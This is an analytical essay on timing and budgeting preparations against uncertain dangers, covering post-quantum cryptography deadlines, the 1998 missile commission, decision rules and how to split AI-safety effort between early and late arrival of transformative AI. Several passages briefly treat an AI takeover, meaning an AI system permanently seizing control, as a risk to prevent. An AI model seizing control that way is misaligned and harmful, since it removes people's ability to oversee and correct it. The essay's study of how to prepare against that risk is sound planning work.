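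The White House's executive order of 22 June 2026, *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks*, gives American civilian agencies until the end of 2030 to change how their most important systems agree on keys, and until the end of 2031 to change their signatures. The inequality supports that order of work, because recorded messages are already at risk and signatures are not. An earlier goal, set in 2022, was to remove as much of the risk as feasible by 2035. Ann Dunkin, a former chief information officer of the Department of Energy, still called the 2031 date "too late. Way too late" in FedScoop's *Agencies have four months to finalize quantum-ready migration plans*.

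Her complaint can be checked against the government's own view of the threat. In *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, the White House budget office's instructions to agencies, Vought (2026) wrote that a machine able to break current encryption may come "in the coming decade". He gave less important systems until 2035 to migrate. If the machine came in mid-2036, at the end of that decade, an important system that migrated at the end of 2030 would have exposed any data sent just before migration that had to stay secret for more than five and a half years. For a system that migrated at the end of 2035, the limit would be six months. Vought gave no probability for the date, so nobody can say how large a risk the government has accepted.

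The deadlines probably reflect what agencies can manage. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Finalizes Post-Quantum Road Map as Agencies Face 2030 Deadlines*, past encryption changes took 10 to 20 years from the publication of a standard to full use. At that pace, a change counted from August 2024 would be complete between 2034 and 2044, but the order allows a little over six years for the most important systems.

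Other deadlines are similar. GSMA's *Post Quantum Government Initiatives by Country and Region* lists 2030 for Australia and 2031 to 2035 for Canada, and Techzine's *Should post-quantum encryption be implemented years earlier?* gives 2030 for critical infrastructure in the European Union. New commercial equipment for American national security systems must support the new algorithms from 2027, according to ExecutiveGov's *NSA to Develop PQC Resources for National Security Systems*. Google aims for 2029. Google policy analyst Eugenia Lostri said in MeriTalk's *Experts Urge Federal Agencies to Move Faster on Quantum Defenses* that recent theoretical advances could greatly reduce the size of the quantum computer an attacker needs.

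#### How large a machine

Quantum computers store information in qubits. Physical qubits are so error-prone that designers have to combine many of them into one reliable "logical" qubit, so estimates of the machine's size depend heavily on how well error correction works.

*Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (Żarski, Miszczak and colleagues, 2026) collects the main estimates up to September 2026. The best-known of these for elliptic curves comes from *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by members of Google's quantum computing group. Two other papers assume less familiar hardware. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (2026) assumes that each qubit is a single atom, and *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026)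 assumes a type of qubit that suppresses one of the two main kinds of error.

| Key to be broken | Assumed hardware | Physical qubits | Running time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA, 2,048 bits (2019 estimate) | Superconducting, links to neighbours only | 20 million | 8 hours | Żarski and colleagues |
| RSA, 2,048 bits (2025) | The same | Under 1 million | Under a week | Żarski and colleagues |
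| RSA, 2,048 bits (2026) | Superconducting, each qubit linked to ten others | Under 100,000 | Nearly a month | Babbush and colleagues |
| RSA, 2,048 bits (October 2026) | Cat qubits | 22,593 | 3.14 days | *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* |
| Elliptic curve, 256 bits (March 2026) | Superconducting, links to neighbours only | Under 500,000 | About 20 minutes | Babbush and colleagues |
| Elliptic curve, 256 bits (March 2026) | Single atoms | 10,000 to 26,000 | Days | *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* |

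The running time in the last row comes from *Brace for impact* (2025), a review that its authors have since updated.

The first two rows use the same hardware assumptions, so better algorithms and error correction alone reduced the requirement more than twentyfold in six years. A forecaster who tracked only the size of existing machines would have missed this. Similarly, in 1940, calculations reduced the estimated critical mass of a bomb from tons to a pound or two.

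The smallest qubit estimates depend on hardware that nobody has yet made to work at that scale, so they are less alarming than they look. Babbush and colleagues consider half a million qubits with simple connections a more feasible goal than a smaller machine with complicated ones. Today's machines have between a few hundred and a few thousand physical qubits. Experimenters have held more than 6,000 atoms in place at once, but have run error-corrected calculations on at most 500.

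Google builds quantum computers, so it benefits if they seem close. Its researchers also kept their circuits secret to avoid helping attackers, and instead published a zero-knowledge proof, which lets others check a claim without learning the method behind it. The proof covers the number of logical qubits and operations, but not the conversion to half a million physical qubits. According to Żarski and colleagues, other researchers openly published a design with similar resource requirements in June 2026, so accepting the logical qubit and operation counts no longer requires trusting Google.

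Babbush and colleagues fear that people will take a "wait-and-see" attitude if they overestimate the size of the quantum computer needed for an attack. They want cryptocurrencies, which use elliptic-curve signatures, to move to post-quantum cryptography and, in the meantime, to adopt simpler protections, such as not reusing public keys and hiding payments until the network has recorded them. But more than 1.7 million bitcoins are in an old format that exposes their public keys, and owners who have lost their private keys can't move their coins, however much warning they get.

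### "Earliest possible" as an official standard

In 1995 American intelligence agencies estimated that no country other than the major nuclear powers would acquire, in the next 15 years, a ballistic missile that could threaten the contiguous 48 states. The estimate left out Alaska and Hawaii, which are closer to North Korea. Critics said it also played down foreign help, the possible sale of complete missiles, and how much a country learns about missiles from launching satellites, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Assessing the Intelligence Community's Report on the Missile Threat*. PBS reports that Robert Gates, a former CIA director who reviewed the estimate, found "no breach of the integrity of the intelligence process".

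Congress was not satisfied and set up a commission under Donald Rumsfeld, a former defence secretary. Leaders of both parties nominated its nine members, who included the hydrogen-bomb designer Richard Garwin. In the Rumsfeld Commission's *Executive Summary*, published on 15 July 1998, the members agreed unanimously that North Korea and Iran could do major damage to the United States "within about five years of a decision" to acquire the capability, and Iraq within ten. They added that the United States might not know for several of those years that the decision had been made.

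The 1995 estimate described what the agencies expected to happen, while the commission described how soon it could happen. The Joint Chiefs of Staff were not persuaded. Their chairman, General Hugh Shelton, wrote to a senator on 24 August that they remained confident of getting the necessary warning. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Missile Controversies* prints his letter beside the commission's statement that there might be "little or no warning".

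A week after Shelton's letter, on 31 August, North Korea fired a three-stage rocket over Japan in a failed attempt to put a satellite into orbit. American analysts had not expected the third stage. The rocket could not have carried a useful weapon to the contiguous United States, and North Korea did not test an intercontinental missile until 4 July 2017.

The 1995 estimate was right about the date, with about seven years to spare. The agencies had less reason to be confident about warning, because an unexpected third stage, the kind of surprise the commission had described, appeared within seven weeks of its report. North Korea's long-range launches in 2006, 2009 and 2012 gave the public years of notice that it was working on large rockets. This supports the Joint Chiefs, although the missile North Korea tested in 2017 was a different design.

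The commission's five-year forecast is harder to score because the five years run from a decision, and nobody outside North Korea knew when that decision was made. Taken literally, the forecast could still be correct if North Korea made its serious decision around 2012. But the report also said that North Korea and Iran were already working on missiles to threaten American territory, which suggested that the five years had begun. If so, the danger was due by about 2003, and the forecast was 14 years too early for North Korea. The Arms Control Association's *Rumsfeld Reprise?* calls the report "spectacularly wrong about its principal premise". Even the Lexington Institute, which is much more sympathetic to the commission, concedes that the threats took more than 15 years to mature, and partly credits nonproliferation efforts for the delay.

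A critic writing for the Arms Control Association in 1998 pointed out that if the decision could have been made in secret years earlier, the threat could appear at any time. Such an estimate can't help a planner choose between starting this year and starting in five years. The commission could have made it usable by adding the chance that the decision had already been made. For example, if that chance was 30%, and every country that decided would succeed in five years, there was a 30% chance of a missile by 2003. Anyone who thought 30% was too high could then have disputed it.

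In 2002 the United States left the treaty that limited missile defences, and in 2004 it installed its first long-range interceptors in Alaska. Being ready 13 years before North Korea's test doesn't show that the decision was wrong. But its supporters would still need to show that the chance of a missile arriving in those years was high enough to justify the cost, and a forecast that a country "could" have one within five years doesn't give that chance.

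### Expected loss, worst cases and regret

The lead-time rule minimises expected loss, so it needs probabilities, but some planners prefer rules that don't use them. A worst-case planner picks the plan whose worst outcome is least bad. A planner who uses minimax regret works out, for each possible date of onset, how much greater the loss would be under each plan than under the best plan for that date. This difference is the plan's regret, and the planner picks the plan whose largest regret is smallest.

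To compare the rules, suppose the government in the invented example can also buy a crash programme, which costs $50 billion and is ready in year 3. The table gives the total cost of each plan in billions of dollars, including the $100 billion loss if the government is unready. It treats the 10% chance of onset after year 40 as a chance that the danger never comes.

| Plan | Onset before year 3 (10%) | Years 3–8 (25%) | Years 8–12 (15%) | Years 12–40 (40%) | Never (10%) | Expected cost | Worst cost | Largest regret |
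|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash programme | 150 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 60 | 150 | **50** |
| Start 8-year measure now | 120 | 120 | 20 | 20 | 20 | **55** | 120 | 70 |
| Start it in year 4 | 117 | 117 | 117 | 17 | 17 | 67 | 117 | 97 |
| Do nothing | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 90 | **100** | 83 |

Expected loss favours starting the ordinary measure now, minimax regret favours the crash programme, and worst-case planning favours doing nothing.

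Worst-case planning gives this odd answer because if onset comes before year 3, every measure is too late and the money is wasted. People who say they are planning for the worst case usually ignore dates that seem too early to be plausible and prepare for the earliest one left. If the planner ignores onset before year 3, the worst cost of the crash programme falls from $150 billion to $50 billion, and the programme becomes the obvious choice. That choice depends on the cutoff, which is a judgement about probability, and the planner would do better to state it.

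Under minimax regret, the government would choose the crash programme because the ordinary measure would cost $70 billion more if onset came between years 3 and 8. The choice would be the same if the panel gave those years a 1% chance, so the rule is a poor guide to spending when there is useful evidence about dates. It is more useful as a check when two plans have nearly the same expected loss. In the example, the crash programme costs only $5 billion more on average and cuts the chance of being unready from 35% to 10%, so a cautious government might reasonably choose it.

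Sarma and colleagues suggest that officials dealing with advanced AI should plan for plausible scenarios that would matter a great deal, rather than debate their exact probabilities. Defence staffs already plan for a war over Taiwan without agreeing on how likely it is. This is good advice for drawing up plans, which costs little. But when a plan needs billions of dollars, officials need a probability to compare it with other uses of the money.

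### Objections to acting early

The earliest plausible date is itself a guess, which is a fair criticism of planning for early dates. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb before every "earliest" date the CIA had given. But starting now can still be the right decision even if the guess is wrong. In the worked example, waiting a year saves $0.8 billion, so the government should start now as long as the chance of onset in the ninth year is above 0.8%. The panel put that chance at 5%, and starting now would still be right if its estimate were six times too high. The case for the crash programme is much more sensitive to errors in the panel's estimates. The programme has a lower expected cost than the ordinary measure only if the chance of onset between years 3 and 8 is above 30%, and the panel put it at 25%.

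If a safeguard due around 2030 were delayed by a year, the chance that the forecast AI event happens before it is ready would rise by about 9 percentage points under Kokotajlo's March 2026 forecast and about 4 under Ord's. These increases differ by only a factor of about two, even though the forecasts concern different events and have different medians. If the safeguard costs little compared with the harm, both forecasts support starting it now.

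A rule that multiplies damage by probability is less likely than it may seem to let tiny probabilities of enormous disasters dominate every budget. Consider a disaster that would cause $100 trillion in damage and has a one in a million chance of happening in the year that a one-year delay would leave unprotected. The delay adds $100 million to the expected loss. At 4% interest, delaying a measure that costs more than $2.5 billion saves more than $100 million, so the rule recommends an immediate start only for measures that cost less than $2.5 billion and would actually work.

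If the damage D has no limit, as when people count the loss of all future generations, a big enough D outweighs any probability, however small. There is usually no evidence to tell a probability of one in a million from one in a billion, so the answer depends on which figure somebody happened to write down. In 1777 the French naturalist Buffon proposed treating any chance below one in 10,000 as zero, since a healthy man of 56 ignores a similar chance of dying within the day. But a government that did this for a hundred separate dangers, each with a chance of one in 20,000, would ignore a combined chance of about 0.5%. A better safeguard is to demand specific evidence for the probability and to rank measures by how much expected loss they prevent per dollar, though no rule fully removes the difficulty when D has no limit.

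Acting early can also commit people to a bad measure. SIKE, a candidate for post-quantum encryption, was still in the American selection process in 2022 when two researchers in Belgium broke it in 62 minutes on an ordinary computer. Anyone who had relied on SIKE alone would have been worse off than with the old encryption, which still takes a quantum computer to break. HAWK, a candidate for digital signatures, had survived two rounds of evaluation, but its designers withdrew it in July 2026 after other researchers published an attack.

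The estimated savings from waiting should include the chance of discovering that the measure doesn't work. Suppose there is a 10% chance that another year of study would show this about the $20 billion measure. Waiting a year then saves about $2.7 billion instead of $0.8 billion. It adds only $4.5 billion to the expected loss, because a measure that doesn't work would not have protected anybody. Starting now is still better, but by a smaller margin. If the chance of finding a fatal flaw were 20%, waiting would be better, because it would save $4.6 billion and add $4 billion to the expected loss.

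Planners can also limit the damage from choosing a bad algorithm. A hybrid scheme encrypts with an old algorithm and a new one together, so that an attacker has to break both, although Vought warns agencies that it is a complicated and expensive stopgap. Cryptographic agility, which NIST (2025) defines as the ability to replace algorithms without losing security or interrupting operations, makes mistakes quicker to correct and shortens the lead time of the next migration. American agencies are spending the first phase of their plans, in 2026 and 2027, largely on finding out where they use vulnerable encryption, which is useful whichever algorithm they choose.

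Starting a race is harder to guard against, because acting early can change F itself. The planner has to subtract D times any increase in the chance of onset that the measure causes. For new encryption the increase is close to zero, since having less to read gives an adversary no reason to build a quantum computer faster. But a rival can respond to missile defences by building more missiles, which was one of the costs of false alarms during the Cold War. The day after the United States left the missile-defence treaty in 2002, Russia said it no longer considered itself bound by START II, an agreement to remove multiple warheads from land-based missiles. START II had never come into force, so the practical loss may have been small. It was still a cost of acting early, and the commission's five-year figure did not help planners weigh it.

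## Dividing effort between early and late arrival

A planner can use the lead-time rule to decide when to start a single measure. But a government or a research field has many possible measures and a limited budget. Some measures would help only if the danger came soon, and others would take a decade to work, so planners also have to divide their effort between the two kinds. Most recent writing on this question is about AI.

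### Ord's argument for planning across all credible dates

In the essay that Forethought published in March 2026, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that nobody should plan for a single date for transformative AI. His argument goes like this:

1. Well-informed people disagree about when transformative AI will arrive, so a reasonable forecast should cover a wide range of dates.
2. The uncertainty will probably last until transformative AI is almost here, when only crude responses will still be possible.
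3. Planners should therefore act now, and their plans should allow for every credible date.

Ord supports the first step by pointing out that anyone with a narrow forecast must think it very unlikely that equally able people who disagree are closer to the truth. These people work in different fields, and nobody is well placed to judge all of their evidence. Many of them have broad forecasts themselves. Ord thinks it would be reasonable for a reader to combine three forecasts from 2023, in which Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil estimated when AI would be able to replace 99% of fully remote jobs.

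This step is less convincing for someone who has evidence that the others lack, such as a researcher who can see an AI company's internal records. An official outside the companies can rarely tell whose evidence is better, so the argument applies well to governments.

The second step is about the date, but people may answer some of the underlying questions long before they can settle the date itself. In 1939 Szilard and Zinn needed only an afternoon to show that uranium releases neutrons when it splits, but the date of a bomb remained uncertain for years.

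The third step rules out a mistake Ord expects from government ministers, who may hear that nobody knows the date and feel free to assume whichever one suits them. Ord compares such a minister to a mayor who learns that the volcano next to his town has a 20% chance of erupting next year, and who carries on as if it won't because the experts consider that outcome credible too.

### Hedging, betting and the five-year book

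Ord recommends hedging against early arrival by preparing for it somewhat more than its probability alone justifies. Betting on early arrival, by contrast, means acting as though it will happen. A researcher who is hedging might spend this year on a safety method for today's AI systems. One who is betting would also drop every project that would take more than two years, and may tell the public that AI will transform the world by 2028.

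Ord thinks governments, academics and civil society should hedge more. He suspects that people who already work on AI risk may have gone from hedging to betting, but he isn't sure, because it is hard to know everything they are working on. In *What timelines to act on*, Delaney suggests analysing how much of their effort goes towards each period.

Ord uses writing a book as an example of work that people may wrongly rule out. He allows about five years for an author to plan a book, find a publisher, write it and wait for it to have an effect. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so the book keeps about 80% of the value it would have without that risk. It is therefore the better choice if its value without the risk would be more than 1.25 times that of the best quick project. Ord had hesitated to write *The Precipice*, his book on threats to humanity's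 survival, because he thought AGI might be too close.

The 80% depends on Ord's forecast. Kokotajlo's median in the same month was 2030, and on that forecast the book would keep less than half its value, so it would have to be more than twice as good as the quick project to be worth choosing. Ord also accepts that direct work on AI safety may be worth more now than later, because fewer people are doing it now. He guesses that if somebody's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it remains the best about half the time after these adjustments.

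Slow projects can make up for the risk by growing. In 2009, Ord and William MacAskill started Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity, and more than 10,000 people have since joined. Ten years ago, Allan Dafoe was trying to found the field of AI governance, which now has hundreds of practitioners. These examples show how large the payoff can be but not how often slow projects achieve it, because Ord chose only successes.

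### A later arrival in a different world

If transformative AI arrives in 2028, the United States will probably have the same president, and the leading companies and main technologies will be much the same as now. Ord contrasts this with arrival in 2035, two presidential elections later. By then, a financial bubble may have burst and ruined today's leading AI companies. American limits on chip exports will have given China 13 years to build its own chip industry, and China may have invaded Taiwan, where the West gets most of its chips. Unemployment caused by AI may have made strict regulation popular. People who warned of AI in the 2020s may have lost influence because nothing dramatic had happened.

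Ord concludes that people who take late arrival seriously should put less effort into plans that depend on who is in power today, and should be more open to plans that look politically impossible. They should also avoid compromising their values to please the current leaders of companies and governments.

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note that its authors call rough, gives examples of work suited to early and late arrival. Detailed plans based on existing safety techniques are most valuable if AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027. If that happens in 2035 or 2045, recruiting students or supporting politicians early in their careers is more useful. Building up AI safety research in China also becomes more valuable because, by the note's estimate, China and the United States are about equally likely to be in the lead by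 2045.

### A worked allocation

The invented panel gives a 20% chance that the technology arrives by year 5. We call this early arrival and treat the other 80% as late arrival. A government spends a share x of its budget on measures for early arrival and the rest on measures for late arrival.

Suppose returns are logarithmic, so that each doubling of the spending on one case raises the chance of success in that case by the same amount. Suppose also that the government counts success after early arrival double, because few other people are preparing for it. It should then choose x to maximise:

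0.2 × 2 × log(x) + 0.8 × log(1 − x)

An extra dollar adds value in proportion to 0.4/x if it is spent preparing for early arrival and 0.8/(1 − x) if it is spent preparing for late arrival. These are equal at the best split, so x = 0.4/(0.4 + 0.8), or one third.

| Assumption changed | Share for early arrival |
|---|---|
| None | 33% |
| Chance of early arrival is 10% | 18% |
| Chance of early arrival is 50% | 67% |
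| Early success has no extra weight | 20% |
| Early success counts five times | 56% |
| Square-root returns, which diminish more slowly | 20% |
| Constant returns | 0% |

With logarithmic returns and no extra weight on either scenario, the share of effort each scenario receives equals its probability. The rise from 20% to 33% is a hedge in Ord's sense.

Without diminishing returns, as in the last row, the government should put everything into whichever case has the larger product of probability and weight, which here is late arrival. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, argues that logarithmic returns are a reasonable approximation when people have very little idea how hard a problem is. If a problem might take anywhere from ten researchers to ten thousand, each doubling of effort has a roughly equal chance of being the one that solves it.

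Fairly large errors in the split do little harm. If the best share for early arrival is one third of the budget, spending 20% or 50% on it instead is about as bad as losing 5% of the budget. Extreme splits do much more harm. Spending only 5% on early arrival is as bad as losing a third of the budget, and spending 90% on it is as bad as losing about 60%. So people who disagree about whether the chance of early arrival is 15% or 30% can still agree on a budget, but someone who spends nearly all of it on one case needs to be very sure of the inputs.

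#### Counting later work

Counting early success double is a rough way to allow for how few people are working on it. The government could instead count other people's spending directly. Suppose the government has $100 million now, and other people will add $400 million before the technology comes if arrival is late, but will have no time to add anything if it is early. With logarithmic returns and no extra weight on early success, early arrival should get 20% of the combined $500 million, which is the government's entire $100 million. If other people would add only $100 million, early arrival should get $40 million. Counting early success double gives the same split as assuming other people would add about $67 million, which is low for a growing field.

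This calculation assumes that any work the government would do today to prepare for late arrival can be paid for later instead. Cotton-Barratt tested how much such an assumption matters by building two models of AI safety work. "Soon" meant that AI roughly as capable as people would arrive within 20 years of 2015, and "later" meant that it would arrive in the 50 years after that. Both models calculate the value of a little extra work on the soon case divided by the value of the same amount of work on the later case.

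In the first model, present work does not affect how much work other people do. The ratio is the product of the odds of soon against later arrival, how much more relevant present work is to the soon case, and how much more work the later case will receive in total. In the second model, work attracts more work, so a 1% increase today leaves the total 1% higher at every later date. The ratio is then the odds multiplied by how much more work the later case has already received.

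Cotton-Barratt collected estimates of these inputs from colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

| Input | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Odds of soon against later | 0.22 | 0.17–1.7 |
| Relevance of present work, soon ÷ later | 1.5 | 0.5–3 |
| Total work by the time of arrival, later ÷ soon | 10 | 1.4–30 |
| Work already done, later ÷ soon | 3 | 1–10 |

With the median estimates, the first model gives a ratio of 0.22 × 1.5 × 10, or 3.3, so extra work on the soon case is about three times as valuable as extra work on the later case. The second gives 0.22 × 3, or 0.66, so work on the later case is about one and a half times as valuable. Cotton-Barratt expects the truth to lie between the two and cautiously favours more work on the soon case. The caution is justified, because only five to eight people estimated each input. The first model's ratio ranges from 0.12, with all inputs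 at their lowest values, to 153, with all at their highest.

The odds of 0.22 correspond to an 18% chance that the technology arrives soon, close to the 20% in the worked example. Cotton-Barratt's "soon" period ended in 2035, and by July 2026 the Metaculus median for a general AI system was October 2032. If early and late arrival were equally likely and nothing else had changed, the second model would also favour working on early arrival, by a factor of three. But many more people now work on AI safety, so the other inputs have probably changed too.

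### The dispute over leverage

Writers on AI use "leverage" to mean how valuable a given effort would be if the technology arrived at a particular date. Leverage is separate from how likely that date is. Those who want to concentrate on early arrival usually argue that present work has the most leverage in that case.

*Timelines to what* reports that one of them, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, argues that if arrival is late, many more people, including world leaders, will probably have started to work on the problem, so one person's present effort will matter less. Present work is also easier to aim at early arrival, since the AI systems of 2028 will be more like today's than those of 2040 will. And an unprepared world may face more danger, which leaves more to reduce. Delaney adds that people who prepare for early arrival can change their plans if it doesn't come, but people who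 prepared only for late arrival can't recover the lost time.

Delaney's point is a good reason to do urgent work first whenever the other work can wait. But some projects have steps that must be done in order, such as founding a field and then training its students, and a large budget in 2034 can't make up for starting them late. Greenblatt himself put only roughly 15% of "decision importance" before 2029, with 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% later. *Timelines to what* finds that these figures favour taking a master's degree over working in 2027 and 2028, before it adjusts for leverage.

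Forethought's research note argues that leverage depends on what people are trying to achieve and what they can contribute. Preventing an AI takeover is worth more the better the future would be without one. The note estimates that a future without a takeover would be 30–50% more valuable if AI research becomes fully automated in 2035 rather than 2027. Someone who could reduce the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 case would therefore need to reduce it by more than 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case to have more leverage there.

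According to the note, experienced researchers and policymakers can plausibly do this because they can start work immediately. Funders probably can't, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars effectively without time to set up organisations and train people. The note concludes that work to prevent a takeover has most leverage if AI research is automated in 2 to 10 years. Direct work matters most towards the near end of that range, and funding towards the far end. Work to improve the future in other ways, such as preventing coups, probably has most leverage if automation is more than 10 years away, because humanity is then more likely to have avoided a takeover.

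These conclusions rest partly on political judgements. The note rates the 2045 future well below the 2035 one, mainly on the judgement that authoritarian governments, especially China's, will have more influence by 2045. A reader who rejects that judgement would have more reason to prepare for late arrival.

### Opportunities that close early

Some work has to happen soon even if AI arrives late. MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse discuss such cases in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. They accept that people can leave some problems to future AI. For example, if AI will soon speed up drug discovery, years of searching for drugs by hand will have little lasting value. But they give several reasons why other opportunities will have gone by the time advanced AI can help:

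- **Precedents.** Governments are setting rules for autonomous weapons now. MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect major new agreements on the use of outer space by about 2027, and the last important one has lasted nearly 60 years.
- **Delays.** Treaties take years to negotiate, officials take years to train, and politicians and company heads often stay in office for years.
- **Ignorance of who will win.** The United States and China could each promise to share the benefits if it develops superintelligent AI first. A country may prefer a certain 20% of the resulting power and wealth to a 20% chance of all of it. Once one country has won, it has no reason to make the promise.

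The space example rests mostly on private correspondence with international civil servants, so the date is uncertain. The promise to share would also be hard to enforce, as MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge.

Their argument still distinguishes when work must be done from which arrival date it helps with, while the worked allocation combines the two. Influencing a space treaty in 2027 is urgent, but most of its benefit may come if AI arrives in 2045. A planner who puts all urgent work in the "early arrival" budget will therefore underestimate how much work must be done now to prepare for late arrival.

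### Measures that help whatever the date

Sarma and colleagues recommend looking first for measures that are useful across many scenarios. They first weighed the argument that preparing too early is a less serious mistake than preparing too late. A government that started in the 2020s would still have useful experts and testing facilities if transformative AI arrived in 2050. But strict rules introduced too soon can burden small companies, concentrate AI in a few large ones and hold back defensive uses of it.

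Sarma and colleagues favour government measures such as hiring technical experts, learning to test AI systems, tracking trends in AI and setting up forums for international cooperation. The value of other measures depends on the arrival date. A government that imposes strict safety requirements in the near term is assuming early arrival, while one that waits to see how AI affects jobs is assuming late arrival. Sarma and colleagues want officials to state these assumptions openly. They also point out that even a government that waits for job losses before acting needs to prepare unemployment insurance and retraining years in advance.

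In the worked allocation, a measure that helps whether the technology arrives early or late can be much less effective than specialised measures and still be the better choice. The best split of specialised spending gives 33 cents of each dollar to early arrival and 67 cents to late arrival. If a dollar spent on a shared measure does as much good in each case as 53 cents of specialised spending, the government does equally well by putting its whole budget into the shared measure, and it does better if the figure is above 53 cents.

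A measure can help with both early and late arrival only if it is ready by the early date. A testing institute that needs six years to hire its staff would be too late if the technology arrived within five. Sarma and colleagues admit that many of the preparations they recommend would not be ready in time if the shortest credible forecasts proved correct.

#### Resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor, who compare AI with electricity, prefer resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it, to drastic measures such as tight restrictions on who may develop AI. Hospitals with spare capacity can treat the victims of an engineered disease or a natural one, and companies with good backups can recover from a cyberattack whether or not AI helped to plan it. A government can justify spending on resilience without settling when, or even whether, AGI will arrive.

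Drastic measures are harder to justify under the same uncertainty. If AI turns out to be an ordinary technology, restricting it to a few companies would give those companies great power and could deprive defenders of useful tools. Attackers also face practical obstacles that laboratory tests leave out, so a new AI ability doesn't automatically give them the advantage.

Resilience works best against harms that a society can survive and repair, and that leave it time to respond. It would do much less against an AI system that had permanently taken control. People who think such a takeover is a serious possibility can support everything on the resilience list and still want restrictions, so the disagreement is about how likely irreversible harm is. Resilient systems also take years to build, and a country that starts late may not have them ready when AI arrives.

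### Individuals, funders and governments

Researchers can specialise in early or late arrival, because only the field's total effort on each matters. If a third of that effort should go to early arrival, individual researchers don't each need to spend a third of their week on it. Someone with contacts inside an AI company may do the most good by working on next year's systems, while a student may do more by training for a career that peaks in the 2040s, even if the two agree on every probability.

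A small funder also has reason to specialise. Suppose others are spending $90 million, the chance of early arrival is 20%, and a new donor adds $10 million, after which nobody will add more. With logarithmic returns and no extra weight, early arrival should get $20 million of the $100 million total. The donor should give everything to early arrival if the others are spending $10 million on it, but everything to late arrival if they are spending $25 million on early arrival, even though her forecast is the same in both cases.

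Individuals may avoid useful work because they fear looking foolish. Cotton-Barratt notes that preparing for an arrival that has a 1% chance of coming soon will probably look like a waste of time afterwards. An author whose book comes out too late may feel equally foolish. A funder that supports many such projects can expect most of them to look wasted and still judge the collection a success, so it can take these risks more easily than one researcher can. It can also judge people by whether their work was sensible when they started it.

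A government can't specialise in this way, because it is responsible for people's safety no matter when AI arrives. In the volcano example, the town would want an evacuation plan it could use this year, and perhaps earthworks to divert the lava, which might take ten years to build. One engineer can reasonably spend her whole career on the earthworks, but the mayor has to make sure somebody is working on the evacuation plan too.

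## Warning signs and actions tied to them

Governments can put off the most expensive measures against a dangerous technology until they see a sign that the danger is close, and save the money if it never comes. Similarly, the mayor of a town beside a volcano doesn't have to evacuate today if tremors always start a week before an eruption and buses can empty the town in two days. Waiting fails if the sign comes too late or nobody acts on it.

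### Assumption-based planning

Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, set out a method that RAND had developed for the US Army. The Army was trying to plan up to 30 years ahead. It had begun by extending trends, which became a poor guide once the Soviet Union collapsed. The RAND method starts instead from the plan that an organisation already has:

1. List the assumptions that the plan depends on. An assumption is important if the plan would have to change significantly should it prove false.
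2. Pick out the ones that could plausibly fail within the planning period.
3. For each of these, choose "signposts", which are events or thresholds that would clearly show that the assumption was becoming more or less likely to fail.
4. Take "shaping" actions to keep the assumption true, or to make it fail if that would be better.
5. Take "hedging" actions to be ready in case it fails anyway.

The first step is harder than it may seem. According to RAND's *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002), a later book on the method, organisations can often trace unwelcome surprises to assumptions they had forgotten they were making. The CIA's 1947 estimate of the earliest Soviet bomb, for example, depended on the assumption that the Soviets had only just started a reactor.

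To find assumptions that might fail, RAND asked 16 of its analysts and visiting officers to imagine they had gone 30 years without news. Each could ask ten yes-or-no questions before judging whether the Army's plans still suited the world. One question was whether the United States was still the world's policeman, an assumption behind the Army's plans.

A signpost has to be clear and should be hard for an opponent to fake. If the United Nations stepped into a conflict in place of the United States, that would count against the Army's assumption, but Dewar and colleagues at RAND thought even seven such cases in a row would not be conclusive. Signs of new weapons are easier to read because the delay between demonstrating a weapon and putting it into service is fairly predictable. Even so, anti-tank weapons came as a surprise in the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, and the RAND group concluded that planners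 should hedge against some new weapons immediately.

Dewar and colleagues' best example comes from the oil company Shell, which was considering a multibillion-dollar platform in the Troll gas field. The platform would pay only if gas stayed expensive, which depended partly on an informal European agreement to buy no more than 35% of its gas from the Soviet Union. Shell's planners worked out what a reforming Soviet government would look like and listed people who might lead it, including Mikhail Gorbachev and one of his future economic advisers. They also tried harder to reduce the platform's cost. The example shows that planners can choose good warning signs years ahead, but it is weaker evidence that they act on them, because the book it was taken from doesn't describe exactly what Shell did when Gorbachev came to power.

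Later researchers have used computers for part of this work. *Robust Decision Making (RDM)* (Lempert, 2019) describes a method in which analysts test a plan against a very large number of possible futures. The conditions under which the plan fails are then natural things to watch for. Dewar and colleagues admitted that nobody could prove in the short term that a planning method works. They considered their own method a success because Army planners found it useful, which is weak evidence.

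### The condition for safe waiting

For each action, Dewar and colleagues ask how soon the assumption could fail, how well planners could foresee the failure, and how long the action would take. Planners can wait if a warning sign will give them enough time to act, or if they could still act quickly enough after the failure. Otherwise they should consider acting now.

If the harm comes all at once, acting afterwards is no use. Waiting for a warning sign is therefore safe only if the sign appears early enough for people to notice it, agree on what to do, and put the response in place before the harm begins.

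Suppose a prototype always appears one to six years before the invented panel's technology, with every gap in that range equally likely. The government notices the prototype at once but needs a year to agree on a response.

| Response | Gap needed | Chance of being ready |
|---|---|---|
| Takes two years, agreed after the sign | 3 years | 60% |
| Takes two years, agreed beforehand | 2 years | 80% |
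| Takes one year, agreed beforehand | 1 year | 100% |
| Takes eight years, agreed beforehand | 8 years | 0% |

Agreeing on the response beforehand helps as much as making it a year faster. The eight-year measure can't wait for this sign at all.

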